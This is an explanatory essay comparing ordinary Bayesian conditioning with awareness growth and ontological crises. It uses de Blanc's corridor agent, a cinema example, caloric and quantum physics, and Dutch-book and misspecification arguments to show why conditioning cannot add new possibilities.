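# Ontological crises and ordinary belief updating: learning within a fixed set of possibilities versus replacing the set

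## How a Bayesian agent represents the world, its beliefs and its goal

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent has defined its goal in terms of one model of the world and comes to believe another model in which that goal has no clear meaning. An agent is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the standard theory of learning, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, an agent spreads probability over a fixed list of ways the world might be and uses evidence to shift probability from some entries to others. People sometimes find that the truth was not on their list and have to change the list itself. The standard theory does not cover this change, and how to make it is much less settled. Economists and philosophers use the term awareness growth for coming to entertain possibilities or distinctions one had not entertained before.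 A goal that refers to the old list may no longer have a clear meaning after the change.

Seeing where the two operations part requires the Bayesian equipment in some detail.

### States, events and conditioning

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls whatever a person is concerned about "the world", and defines a state of the world as a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. The state space is the set of all states the agent allows for. These states are mutually exclusive (no two can hold together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must hold), so exactly one is true.

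In that definition, what counts as "relevant" depends on the question. If the only question is whether an egg is rotten, the world has two states, although a real egg has many other features. For a dozen eggs there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. An event is a set of states. "Exactly one egg is rotten" is a set of 12 states, and "the brown egg is rotten" is a set of 2,048. Savage saw the appeal of using one enormous world, the entire history of the universe, for every problem. His main objection was that such a world is vague and probably can't be made precise without ruining its universality. So in practice an agent works with a small world that includes only what is relevant to the problem at hand.

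A prior is the assignment of probabilities that the agent has before the evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual requirements: no state has a negative probability, the probabilities of all the states sum to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum over the states in it. Learning then works by conditioning. Suppose the agent learns that event E obtains, and learns nothing beyond that. It sets the probability of every state outside E to zero and multiplies the probabilities of the remaining states by a common factor, so that they sum to 1 again. As a formula, the new probability of any event A is

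P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

where P(A | E) reads "the probability of A given E", and P(E) has to be greater than zero. Because the factor is common, two states that both fit the evidence keep their ratio. An agent that thought one of them twice as likely as the other still does.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule differently, into two conditions that together are equivalent to it. Certainty requires the agent to give E probability 1 after learning it. Rigidity requires that the probability of anything else given E stay the same. They describe the underlying maxim, to hold fixed whatever the learning experience does not directly affect, as conservative. They also make explicit that the agent must already have entertained E, so E has to be in the space of possibilities before the agent can learn it.

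### A corridor with four places

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four places in a row. At each step it can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

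| Place | "Move left" leads to | "Move right" leads to | What the agent sees | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | left end | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | neither end | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | neither end | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | right end | 1 |

De Blanc calls this kind of model a finite state model and writes it with matrices. Each of the two actions has a 4×4 matrix of the probabilities of moving from any place to any other, and a single 3×4 matrix gives the probability of each signal at each place. In the corridor every entry is 0 or 1 because nothing is random, but the general form allows for chance. The actions and signals are fixed features of the agent's body, and only the hidden states between them can be revised.

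Suppose the agent starts with no idea where it is and gives each place probability 1/4. It looks and sees "neither end". That event contains places 2 and 3, so its prior probability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The probabilities of places 1 and 4 drop to zero, and those of places 2 and 3 each rise from 1/4 to (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

Once the agent also moves, each update has two parts. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, who attach this calculation to a language model so that it can plan when part of the situation is hidden, give the standard recipe. The agent first works out where its action will probably have taken it, and then conditions that prediction on what it sees:

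predicted(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

new(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · predicted(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) · predicted(s″)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and Z is the chance of observation o in the state the agent has reached. The agent must first use T to predict the new state, then use Z to account for the observation. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake, and they point out that this gives wrong probabilities whenever the state can change between observations.

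In the corridor, the agent that gives probability 1/2 each to places 2 and 3 now moves right. It predicts that it is at place 3 or place 4, with probability 1/2 each. If it then sees "right end", it becomes certain that it is at place 4, and if it sees "neither end", it becomes certain that it is at place 3.

### The goal

The last column of the table is the agent's utility function, which assigns each state (or event) a number for how much the agent wants it. The usual rule for choosing an act, as *Decision Theory* states it, is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the act with the higher total, called its expected utility. If the agent is unsure whether it is in place 2 or 3 and looks one step ahead, moving right has expected utility 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and moving left has expected utility 0, so it moves right.

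In Savage's slightly different scheme, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and the person cares about the consequences. In his example, a cook takes over an omelet after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and must decide what to do with a sixth. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the other five and leaves no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first saves the omelet either way but leaves a saucer to wash. De Blanc instead assigns utilities directly to the states of the agent's model. The difference is fairly minor, since a consequence is also a description, in some vocabulary, of how things might go. In both schemes, the utility function assigns numbers only to the items on one particular list, which is its domain.

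### Doubt about the model itself

So far the agent has been unsure where it is but sure how the corridor works. The four-place corridor is its ontology, meaning the entities, states and relations it uses to model its world. The corridor is also a hypothesis, a model that gives probabilities to observations. A more cautious agent would consider several hypotheses, and it could move from one to another without changing its list of possibilities.

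Savage addressed a version of this point in his omelet example. The cook may not know what follows from each act, being unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage's solution was to describe the world with four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this solution works "in the greatest generality".

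Engineers also treat a model's unknown parameters as hidden states of the system, so the machine keeps one joint probability distribution over the parameters and the physical state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this approach to a branch of control theory from the early 1960s that dealt with machines that have to learn about a system while steering it.

The corridor shows how this works. Suppose the agent suspects that its motors may be wired the wrong way round, so that "move right" takes it left. It now has two models, normal and swapped, and four places in each, which makes eight states. It gives each of them 1/8. After it sees "neither end", four pairs remain at 1/4 each: normal wiring at place 2 or 3, and swapped wiring at place 2 or 3. It issues the command "move right" and sees "right end". Under normal wiring the chance of that signal was 1/2, and under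 swapped wiring it was zero. Bayes' theorem, which is conditioning applied to hypotheses, reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

The posterior probability of the normal wiring is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/4) = 1. By conditioning alone, the agent has learned both where it is and how its motors work from a single observation.

A prior over several models is therefore still a prior over one fixed space, whose points are pairs of a model and a state within that model. This makes ordinary learning more powerful than it first appears, and a switch from one theory to another is not by itself evidence of anything beyond conditioning. But someone must have thought of the alternative beforehand, just as Savage's cook had already asked whether a bad egg spoils an omelet.

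De Blanc ends his paper by suggesting that a single large model might remove the need to distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the state within it. But he imagines a programmer who assigns utilities to only some of that model's states, so the agent has to generalize to the rest. Merging the models therefore puts all the agent's beliefs into one space but doesn't settle what its goal is in states without an assigned utility.

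### The fifth place

Now suppose that the corridor has five places. An agent whose designer had allowed for both lengths would have nine states, four for the short corridor and five for the long one, and it would learn the length by conditioning, as it learned about its motors. De Blanc's agent has only the original four states. These form sixteen events, each about which of the four places the agent occupies. None of them means "the corridor has five places", so the agent cannot assign that claim any probability, even a low one. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish ordinary learning, which constrains the agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, from awareness growth, which revises the space. If the agent does somehow come to believe in the five-place corridor, its utility function will not tell it which place to prefer, because the function lists four numbers for the places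 of a corridor that does not exist and none for the five places that do. This is true even though, to a human reader, the goal "stand at the right end" seems to carry over easily to the longer corridor.

### Where the term comes from

De Blanc wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to define it over an ontology the programmer understands, but an agent that can never improve on that ontology will not be very capable. If the agent does upgrade its ontology, its original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and it must resolve this before it can make plans. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a way to translate the old utilities into the new model. He described the method as ad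 hoc and intended it as a starting point for others.

His example from physics is harder than the corridor example. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, which in its model depends on the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. In the new model, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and they may not appear in it at all. The agent's utility now depends on a term that refers to nothing in its world.

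Physicists do define temperature in quantum terms, but that definition is additional theory that was not part of the agent's original utility function. The agent needs some reason to interpret its old goal using this definition rather than some other quantity that behaves similarly.

The term caught on at LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. The forum's wiki entry, *Ontological Crisis*, lists a May 2011 post on de Blanc's paper and Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* from December 2012. Usage there is looser than de Blanc's. The wiki applies the term to the crisis that any agent, human or not, goes through when its model of reality changes. Its example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on the old view have become obsolete or even nonsensical. De Blanc's narrower sense is more useful, because many changes of model leave a goal intact. Wei Dai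 described the problem as translating a utility function so that its domain is the set of states of the new model, and doubted that people do anything like this. As far as he could tell, they keep their old ontology and utilities, and use the formulas of the new physics only in certain limited circumstances.

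## Learning a fact, refining, expanding and replacing the state space

Adding a fifth place to the corridor and moving from classical to quantum physics both change an agent's list of states, but they differ in how much of the old list the agent can still use. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats revising the list and extending one's beliefs to the new list as separate stages, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the revision before they can state a rule for extending beliefs. That order seems right, because any rule for carrying probabilities over needs to specify which new states correspond to which old ones.

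### Four kinds of change

Call the list of states S before the change and S′ after it.

When an agent learns a fact, its list of possible states stays the same (S′ = S) and only the probabilities change. A state remains on the list even if its probability drops to zero.

In a refinement, the agent splits old states into finer ones. Each new state is a more detailed version of exactly one old state, so a function f from S′ to S maps each new state to the old state it came from. Every old state has at least one new state that maps to it, and at least one old state has several.

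An expansion keeps the old states and adds others that are incompatible with all of them. Here the function g runs the other way, from S to S′, and takes each old state to its counterpart on the new list. No two old states share a counterpart, and at least one state in S′ is not the counterpart of any old state.

If neither f nor g exists, the change is a replacement. The new states do not refine the old ones, and the new set does not include the old ones.

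These functions must respect what the states mean. The existence of a function is not enough, because any list of eight items can be mapped onto any list of four. The function f counts only if the truth of a new state guarantees the truth of the old state it maps to, and g counts only if each old state describes the same situation as its counterpart.

One can classify a change by supposing that each new state is true in turn and asking which old state would then be true. If the answer is always exactly one old state, and the list of states has grown, the change is a refinement. If all the old states are still on the list, but some new states make every old state false, it is an expansion. If the old states are gone, and the new ones make them false or leave open which of them was true, it is a replacement.

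### An evening at the cinema

In Steele and Stefánsson's everyday example, you are deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one international film each evening, and you can't find out which film is showing without going there. You think it will be in French or German and will be either a thriller or a comedy. The table shows several ways your list of possibilities might change.

| What you have thought of | States on your list | Number |
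|---|---|---|
| Two languages, two genres | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy | 4 |
| Also that the language may be hard or easy | each of the four in a hard and an easy version | 8 |
| Also that the film may be a drama | the original four, French drama, German drama | 6 |
| Both of these | two languages, three genres, two levels of difficulty | 12 |

If a friend tells you that tonight's film is in German, you learn a fact. You now assign zero probability to both French states, but the list of states doesn't change.

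Suppose instead you realise that your enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is, because your French and German are poor. This is a refinement, since each of the eight new states maps back to an old one. For example, "French thriller in easy language" maps back to "French thriller". If you come across reviews of dramas and realise that the film might be one, your list expands, because you had assumed the film could only be a thriller or a comedy.

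The number of states does not distinguish these changes. Steele and Stefánsson note that the difficulty of the language might vary only in French. Then only the two French states split, which gives six states, the same number as after thinking of drama. The last row of the table combines refinement and expansion, since eight of its twelve states map back to the original four and the four drama states map to none of them.

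### Possibilities as truth assignments

To make the distinction precise, Steele and Stefánsson build states out of basic propositions, which are claims that contain no "and", "or" or "not". A possibility is an assignment of true or false to every basic proposition the agent is aware of. At first you are aware of four basic propositions: French, German, Thriller and Comedy. That makes 2⁴ = 16 assignments, but you assume a film has exactly one language and one genre, so you rule out all but four as inconsistent.

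Awareness grows when the agent acquires new basic propositions. The "length" of a possibility is the number of basic propositions that are true in it, so "French thriller" has length two. Adding Hard and Easy gives 64 truth assignments, of which eight are consistent, each with length three. Adding Drama instead gives 32 assignments, of which six are consistent, each still with length two. The first change is a pure refinement, which increases the number of possibilities and makes at least some of them longer. The second is a pure expansion, which increases the number without making any longer.

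On the expanded list, "French thriller" must also assign false to Drama, so strictly speaking it is a different assignment from the old one. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this problem by identifying a possibility with the propositions that are true in it. But because of the difference, they still describe all awareness growth as the replacement of one possibility space by an entirely new one. In that wide sense even the cinema cases are replacements, so the narrower sense defined above is more useful for sorting them.

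An agent in their model can add basic propositions but never drops any. The model therefore does not represent replacement in the narrower sense, such as when a physicist gives up the vocabulary of an old theory.

### Two other ways of dividing the cases

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) gives another division. Someone has received a wrapped book, thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If the person realises that the book may be a paperback or a hardback, two states become four. This growth is orthogonal, because the new distinction is logically independent of the old one. If the person realises that poems may be in prose or in verse, only the "poems" state splits, and the growth is internal. If the person comes to think of a collection of short stories, a possibility incompatible with both old states, the growth is lateral.

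Orthogonal and internal growth are both refinements, but orthogonal growth splits every existing possibility, while internal growth splits only some. In the cinema example, difficulty is orthogonal if it applies to both languages and internal if it applies only to French. De Canson starts with three types of growth but goes on to argue that lateral growth, which looks like expansion, is also refinement, because a list with the entry "some other kind of book" already has an entry that can be split to add short stories. Economists make a similar distinction between coarse awareness, in which a person misses distinctions, and restricted awareness, in which a person leaves possibilities out. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025), a paper on people whose awareness differs, treats that distinction as crucial.

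Stuart Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), written for work on AI safety, gives a more general version of the map. In this formalism, a model consists of a set F of features, a set E of environments and a probability distribution Q. Features are properties such as the temperature at a given place and time. A feature may have several values or none; for example, white light has many frequencies and no height. Environments are the combinations of feature values that the model allows, so they correspond to states.

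Let the new model be (F*, E*, Q*). Armstrong's definition requires a function q from some part of the new environments onto all of the old ones. Through q, the new model gives probabilities for the old environments:

Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here E₁ and E₂ are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q maps into E₁. The new model refines the old one if these probabilities are at least as good as the old model's, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

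This use of "refinement" is broader than the one above, because q may leave out some new environments. In the mixed cinema case, q covers the eight states that are not dramas and drops the difficulty. Armstrong's examples include extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system, which is an expansion, and allowing planets in a model to rotate, which is a refinement in both senses. The formalism also doesn't require a new environment to make its old counterpart true, only that the predictions are no worse.

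Armstrong's list includes feature splintering, in which there is no single natural way to extend the feature q to all the new environments. One example is projecting the inertial mass of general relativity back onto Newtonian mechanics. The two theories match only over a certain range. A yes-or-no test for replacement can't capture this partial match. Physicists who give up a theory can usually still use its states as approximations for some purposes.

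### Corridors, heat and quantum states

In the corridor example, whether the agent is only learning a fact depends on the state space it starts with. Suppose the agent whose nine states cover both lengths gives each state a probability of 1/9. It sees "left end", which leaves place 1 of the short corridor and place 1 of the long corridor at 1/2 each. It then moves right three times. In the short corridor it would now see "right end", but it sees "neither end" and becomes certain that the corridor is long. It has learned a fact, even though it has changed its mind about the structure of its world.

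None of the four states of De Blanc's agent fits this observation. Suppose the agent somehow thinks of the longer corridor. If it adds five states and keeps the original four, it has expanded its list. If it goes straight from the four to the five, it has replaced the list, because the third place in a corridor of five is not a version of any place in a corridor of four. But the agent could have reached the same position by expanding its list to nine states and then ruling out the short corridor by conditioning. So the episode can be called a replacement or an expansion followed by learning, depending on whether one counts the intermediate stage.

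Any two theories that contradict each other allow the same decomposition, provided that the agent can hold both on one list. Replacements in which the old and new states overlap decompose differently. Someone who sorts eggs into brown and white, and later only into large and small, has replaced the old list without splitting its entries or adding to them. Both lists come from a finer one with four entries, such as "large and brown", so the person could have refined the old list and then dropped the colours. *Do You Know What I Mean?* builds joint lists of this kind for pairs of languages whose states cut across each other. It combines the ultrafilters of the two languages, and in a finite language an ultrafilter amounts to a complete, consistent description, which is a state. An agent that has not yet made the change cannot build a joint list this way, because it has only the old language.

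Heat is a less clear-cut case. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies into cold ones and is never created or destroyed. Later physicists took heat to be the motion of molecules. A caloric state specifies how much fluid each body contains, and a molecular state specifies each molecule's position and speed. As long as bodies only warm and cool one another, one can interpret the amount of caloric as thermal energy and map each molecular state to a caloric state.

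The map between molecular and caloric states fails for friction. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of fluid. Even where the map works, the corresponding caloric state is false, because there is no fluid. By the strict test, moving from caloric to molecular states is therefore a replacement. For someone whose old states included only the temperatures of bodies, with no theory of what heat is, adopting molecular states would have been a refinement.

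For some people, the change from the fluid theory to the motion theory could have been ordinary learning. Lavoisier and Laplace set out both theories in their 1783 memoir on heat. A reader who gave each some probability could have come to favor the motion theory by conditioning on evidence, and then refined it as physicists worked out the details.

The move from classical to quantum physics is probably the clearest replacement. A classical state gives every particle an exact position and momentum. On the standard account, no quantum state does this, so a quantum state does not determine which classical state would have been true, and the change is therefore not a refinement. It is not an expansion either, because the classical states do not reappear among the quantum ones. The two theories make nearly the same predictions for large objects, and a partial map like Armstrong's is available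 for those. As with the corridor, a physicist who kept "the world is classical" as a possibility beside the quantum states would have expanded the list first and ruled out the classical part later.

### Realising what one already believed

Suppose you believe that the cinema shows only thrillers on Fridays, and you know that today is Friday, but you have not put the two together. When you do, the probability you give to the comedies drops to zero, although your list of possibilities is the same and you have observed nothing new. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives a similar case, in which a philosopher considers three propositions for some time, then sees how they are related and changes some of the probabilities. Such a change fits none of the four kinds. The standard theory assumes that an agent has already drawn every consequence of its beliefs, so it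 leaves no room for this kind of discovery.

This can be hard to distinguish from awareness growth. In one version of Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, you think the owner is simple-minded. Once you have thought of the difficulty of the language, you expect it to be easy, and since you associate easy language with thrillers, you become more confident that the film is a thriller. A critic could object that you should have reached this conclusion before. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but it had not occurred to you that language was one of the ways a film could be easy or hard. The reply is convincing for this example because a proposition needed for the inference was missing, whereas in the Friday case every proposition was already available.

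You can also add a state without adding a basic proposition. You might realise that a film can be half in French and half in German, a combination you had ruled out as inconsistent. "French and German thriller" is a new state, incompatible with all four of the old ones, so by the test with maps your list has expanded. Steele and Stefánsson's definition does not cover this case, because it ties awareness growth to new basic propositions.

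### What was on the list beforehand

All of this assumes that we can tell what was on an agent's list. That is easy with a program like de Blanc's, because the programmer wrote the list, but it is not easy with people.

Mahtani describes a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and gives probability 1/2 each to the landlord and to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, the guest treats "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" as the same possibility. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If the old list was "landlord or tenant", this is a refinement, because "tenant" has split in two. If the old list was "landlord or Bob", it is an expansion. Steele and Stefánsson propose treating mixtures as a refinement and an expansion that happen one after the other, but Mahtani points out that this episode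 cannot be separated in that way.

Their measure of length has the same ambiguity. If Landlord, Tenant and Bob are all basic propositions, the old states have lengths one and two, and the new state "another tenant" has length two. No state has become longer, so the change is an expansion. If only Landlord and Tenant are basic, both old states have length one, and the change is a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson accept that their definitions depend on the agent's language, and regard this as a real feature of awareness. The guest's case can be settled by writing out everything the guest took for granted. The old state was then "a tenant, who is Bob", which is false if the tenant is someone else. But it is often unclear how much a person was taking for granted.

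Mahtani also argues that many supposed cases of awareness growth do not change the list. If the singer shouted a complaint about the water that revealed that the landlord has two tenants, a first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, but a close friend who had stayed in the flat many times would be astonished. Neither had consciously considered another tenant. Mahtani explains their different reactions by proposing that both already had some attitude to the possibility, perhaps a probability, without being conscious of it. If it was a probability, they learned of the other tenant by ordinary conditioning.

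This is persuasive in the case of tenants, since both visitors had the concept and could have answered a question about it. Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts. It is hard to see what attitude, conscious or unconscious, a physicist in 1800 could have had towards a quantum state.

### A changed list and a lost goal

Discussions of ontological crises often conflate the claim that the agent's state space has changed with the claim that its goal no longer has a clear meaning, but either can be true without the other.

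A refinement never has to leave a goal undefined, because each new state can take the utility of the old state it came from, so that u′(s′) = u(f(s′)). Armstrong calls a reward function that satisfies this condition a refactoring of the old one, and defines reward splintering as the absence of a unique natural refactoring. Copying the old utilities may still be a poor choice. In an example from *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each is indifferent between sharing it and fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing is better for both than fighting and another is worse. They had already assigned a value to sharing, but not separate values to the two ways of doing it.

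De Blanc points out that an agent whose goal concerns only its own observations avoids the crisis even when its state space is replaced, because the set of possible observations stays the same. An agent whose only goal was to see the signal "right end" could replace the four-place corridor with any other model, and its goal would still be defined. De Blanc finds this an unsatisfactory way to build agents, because their builders care about what happens in the world and a signal is only a proxy for that.

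Conversely, an agent can suffer a great upheaval without any change to its list of states. The LessWrong wiki's believer who loses faith may always have given some probability to there being no God. Losing faith is then conditioning, and a complete utility function would already have assigned utilities to the godless states. The believer may find little left worth pursuing, but the goal is as well defined as before. By contrast, de Blanc's agent with a single large model has utilities for only some of its states, so evidence could move all of its probability onto states without utilities. The agent would then have no way to compare its options, even though its list of states had not changed.

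## Why conditioning cannot add a possibility, and what it does instead

The agent that had listed both corridor lengths learned that its corridor had five places when it moved right three times from the left end and saw "neither end". De Blanc's agent, which has listed only the four-place corridor, gives that signal probability zero. To condition on the signal, E, it would have to divide P(A and E) by P(E) for every place A. Both are zero, so each new probability is 0/0.

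### The argument

Romanovskiy's (2022) thesis on awareness growth, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains why conditioning cannot add a possibility. The argument has three premises.

1. The agent has probabilities only for the events that it can build from its list of states S, and S as a whole has probability 1.
2. The agent changes its probabilities only by conditioning on some event E in that collection, where P(E) is greater than zero.
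3. Conditioning on E gives each event A the new probability P(A and E) / P(E).

"A and E" is a part of A, so it cannot be more probable than A. If P(A) is zero, the numerator is zero and so is the new probability of A. Since "S and E" is just E, the new probability of S is P(E) / P(E) = 1. The same reasoning applies to every later update. Conditioning can remove states and rescale the probabilities of those that remain, but an event that starts at zero stays at zero and the old list as a whole stays at 1.

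Mathematicians call the collection of events an algebra. A proposition outside the algebra has no probability, not even zero, so the formula has no numerator for it. Someone could add the proposition by hand, but if it is incompatible with all the old states, and their probabilities already total 1, it must get probability zero and, by the result above, stay there. Romanovskiy's example is general relativity, which no nineteenth-century physicist had considered. A physicist who added it to a complete list of older theories would have to give it probability zero, and no later success of the theory could raise that.

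This applies to expansions. In a refinement, the new proposition overlaps the old states, so it can take a share of their probability. If "French thriller" has probability 1/4, its hard and easy versions could get 1/8 each, or 1/5 and 1/20. Conditioning doesn't force either version to zero, but it also doesn't determine the split.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject one of them. Some philosophers reserve probability for a catch-all hypothesis, and others assume the list already contains every theory anyone could think of. Another option is to keep the list and change the rule for learning.

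### Uncertain evidence and impossible evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule in 1965, for evidence that leaves the agent less than certain. Suppose the agent gives each of its four places probability 1/4 and sees the signal in poor light. It becomes 80% confident that the signal is "neither end". Jeffrey's rule takes a set of mutually exclusive, jointly exhaustive events E₁, E₂, … and the new probabilities q₁, q₂, … that experience has given them, and spreads the change over everything else:

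P_new(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) · qᵢ

The probabilities of places 2 and 3 rise to 0.4 each, and those of places 1 and 4 fall to 0.1 each. Steele and Stefánsson point out that Jeffrey's rule drops the condition they call Certainty but keeps Rigidity, and that it does not help with awareness growth. The events Eᵢ must already be in the algebra, and because the new probabilities qᵢ sum to 1, the possibilities already listed keep all the probability.

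A more radical change is to allow conditioning on events of probability zero, and there are good reasons to want this. A dart hits any exact point on a board with probability zero, yet given that it hit a particular point in the upper half, the probability that it hit the upper half is surely 1. Some theories of probability therefore treat P(A | E) as basic rather than defining it as a ratio. Steele and Stefánsson leave open how an agent should respond when it learns something it had given probability zero.

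Suppose the corridor agent's list includes histories in which a motor fails, all with probability zero. A theory that permits conditioning on events of probability zero would let the agent decide in advance that, if it ever saw "neither end" after three moves, it would conclude that one move had failed and that it was at place 3. It would then have an answer where the usual formula gives 0/0, but the answer would be wrong, because the agent is really at the fourth of five places. If the list contains no history that fits the signal, the event is empty, and the agent can't condition on it even with this theory. The theory can give probability to a state that the agent had listed at zero, but in both cases no state of a five-place corridor can gain probability, because none is on the list.

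### What the betting arguments cover

A defender of conditioning might reply that revising beliefs in any other way is irrational. To support this, they might cite the philosopher David Lewis's argument that an agent who plans to depart from conditioning is open to a Dutch book. This is a set of bets, each of which the agent considers fair, that together lose money whatever happens.

The agent that gives each of the four places probability 1/4 has a probability of 1/2 for place 3 given "neither end". If it plans to move to 0.7 instead when it sees that signal, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee it a loss. Before the signal, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 50 cents. The ticket pays a dollar if the agent is at place 3, and the agent refunds the price if the signal is not "neither end". The agent considers this fair by its current probabilities. If "neither end" appears,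 the bookmaker sells the agent an identical ticket for 70 cents, which the agent now considers fair too. The tickets cancel, and the agent has lost 20 cents. The bookmaker also makes a side bet at even odds before the signal, in which the agent wins 10 cents if the signal is "neither end" and loses 10 cents otherwise. With both bets, the agent loses 10 cents whatever the signal is.

To set this up, the bookmaker needs the agent's price for a bet on the signal, its price for a bet on place 3 given the signal, and its plan for what to believe afterwards. These exist only if the signal is on the agent's list. The agent has no price for "the corridor has five places" and no plan for what to believe after discovering it, and a bookmaker who described the bet would make the agent aware of the possibility. Someone who already knew about the fifth place could still make money from the agent, but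 only by knowing more about the corridor than the agent does.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes a similar point about logic. To be safe from every Dutch book, an agent would have to know all the consequences of its own beliefs, because anyone who has worked out a consequence the agent missed can win money from the agent. The betting argument therefore gives a good reason to condition on evidence one could have listed beforehand, but it does not show that an agent who changes the list by some other method has made a mistake.

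### New theories and old evidence

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of new theories. Steele and Stefánsson credit Clark Glymour with raising it in 1980, as the counterpart to the problem of old evidence, and cite John Earman's 1992 discussion. The problem of old evidence arises because a fact E that the agent already knows has probability 1, and if P(E) = 1 then P(H | E) = P(H). Conditioning on a known fact therefore cannot raise the probability of any hypothesis H, however well H explains it.

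Both problems arose with general relativity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. Before then, physicists had not considered the theory, so they had not assigned it a probability that conditioning could raise. By the time they could consider it, the discrepancy was already well established, so conditioning on it could not raise the theory's probability much. Yet physicists counted the orbit as strong support for the theory. Estimating how surprising the orbit would have been to someone who didn't know about it requires a prior that no physicist in 1915 held.

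### Blaming the motors

Agents rarely meet evidence to which they assigned probability zero, because designers usually allow for error. Suppose each of the corridor agent's moves fails with probability 0.1, leaving it where it was. The agent starts at the left end, tries to move right three times, and then looks.

| Signal after three moves | Four-place model | Five-place model |
|---|---|---|
| left end | 0.001 | 0.001 |
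| neither end | 0.270 | 0.999 |
| right end | 0.729 | 0 |

In the four-place model, the agent sees "neither end" if one or two of the three moves fail, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.27. Conditioning on this observation gives coherent probabilities of 0.9 for place 3, where the agent would be after one failure, and 0.1 for place 2, where it would be after two. But the corridor has five places, and the most likely explanation is that no move failed and the agent is at the fourth.

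Suppose the agent repeats the walk from the left end 20 times and sees "neither end" every time. Under its four-place model, the probability of this is 0.27²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². Under the five-place model, it is 0.98. An agent that had listed the longer corridor and given it a probability of only one in a million would now be almost certain of it. The four-place agent has only one hypothesis about the corridor's length, which keeps probability 1 however badly it predicts, so the agent concludes that its motors failed on every walk.

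A more flexible agent can go wrong in a less obvious way, by fitting the data better with a false belief about its own motors. Suppose the agent starts without knowing the failure rate f and learns it from its walks. In the four-place model, the probability of "neither end" after three moves is then 3f(1 − f), which reaches its maximum of 0.75 when f is 1/2. After enough walks, the agent becomes confident that about half its moves fail, although the true rate is one in ten.

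### When every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is the true distribution of the data. The opposite assumption, realizability, is that the set includes the true distribution and gives it positive probability. Conditioning has strong guarantees under this assumption. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent's probability for the true theory almost surely converges to 1 if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the agent has a finite or countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one. They use this result to bound the probability that an AI system's action will do harm, and the bound holds only if the true theory has positive prior probability.

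They add that if the truth is missing, the probability gathers instead on the theories nearest to it. "Nearest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the true distribution and p is the distribution according to some hypothesis, the divergence is

D(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence is zero when the hypothesis's distribution matches the true one. Otherwise it measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts than the true distribution would, as the average difference in log probability per observation. If the hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

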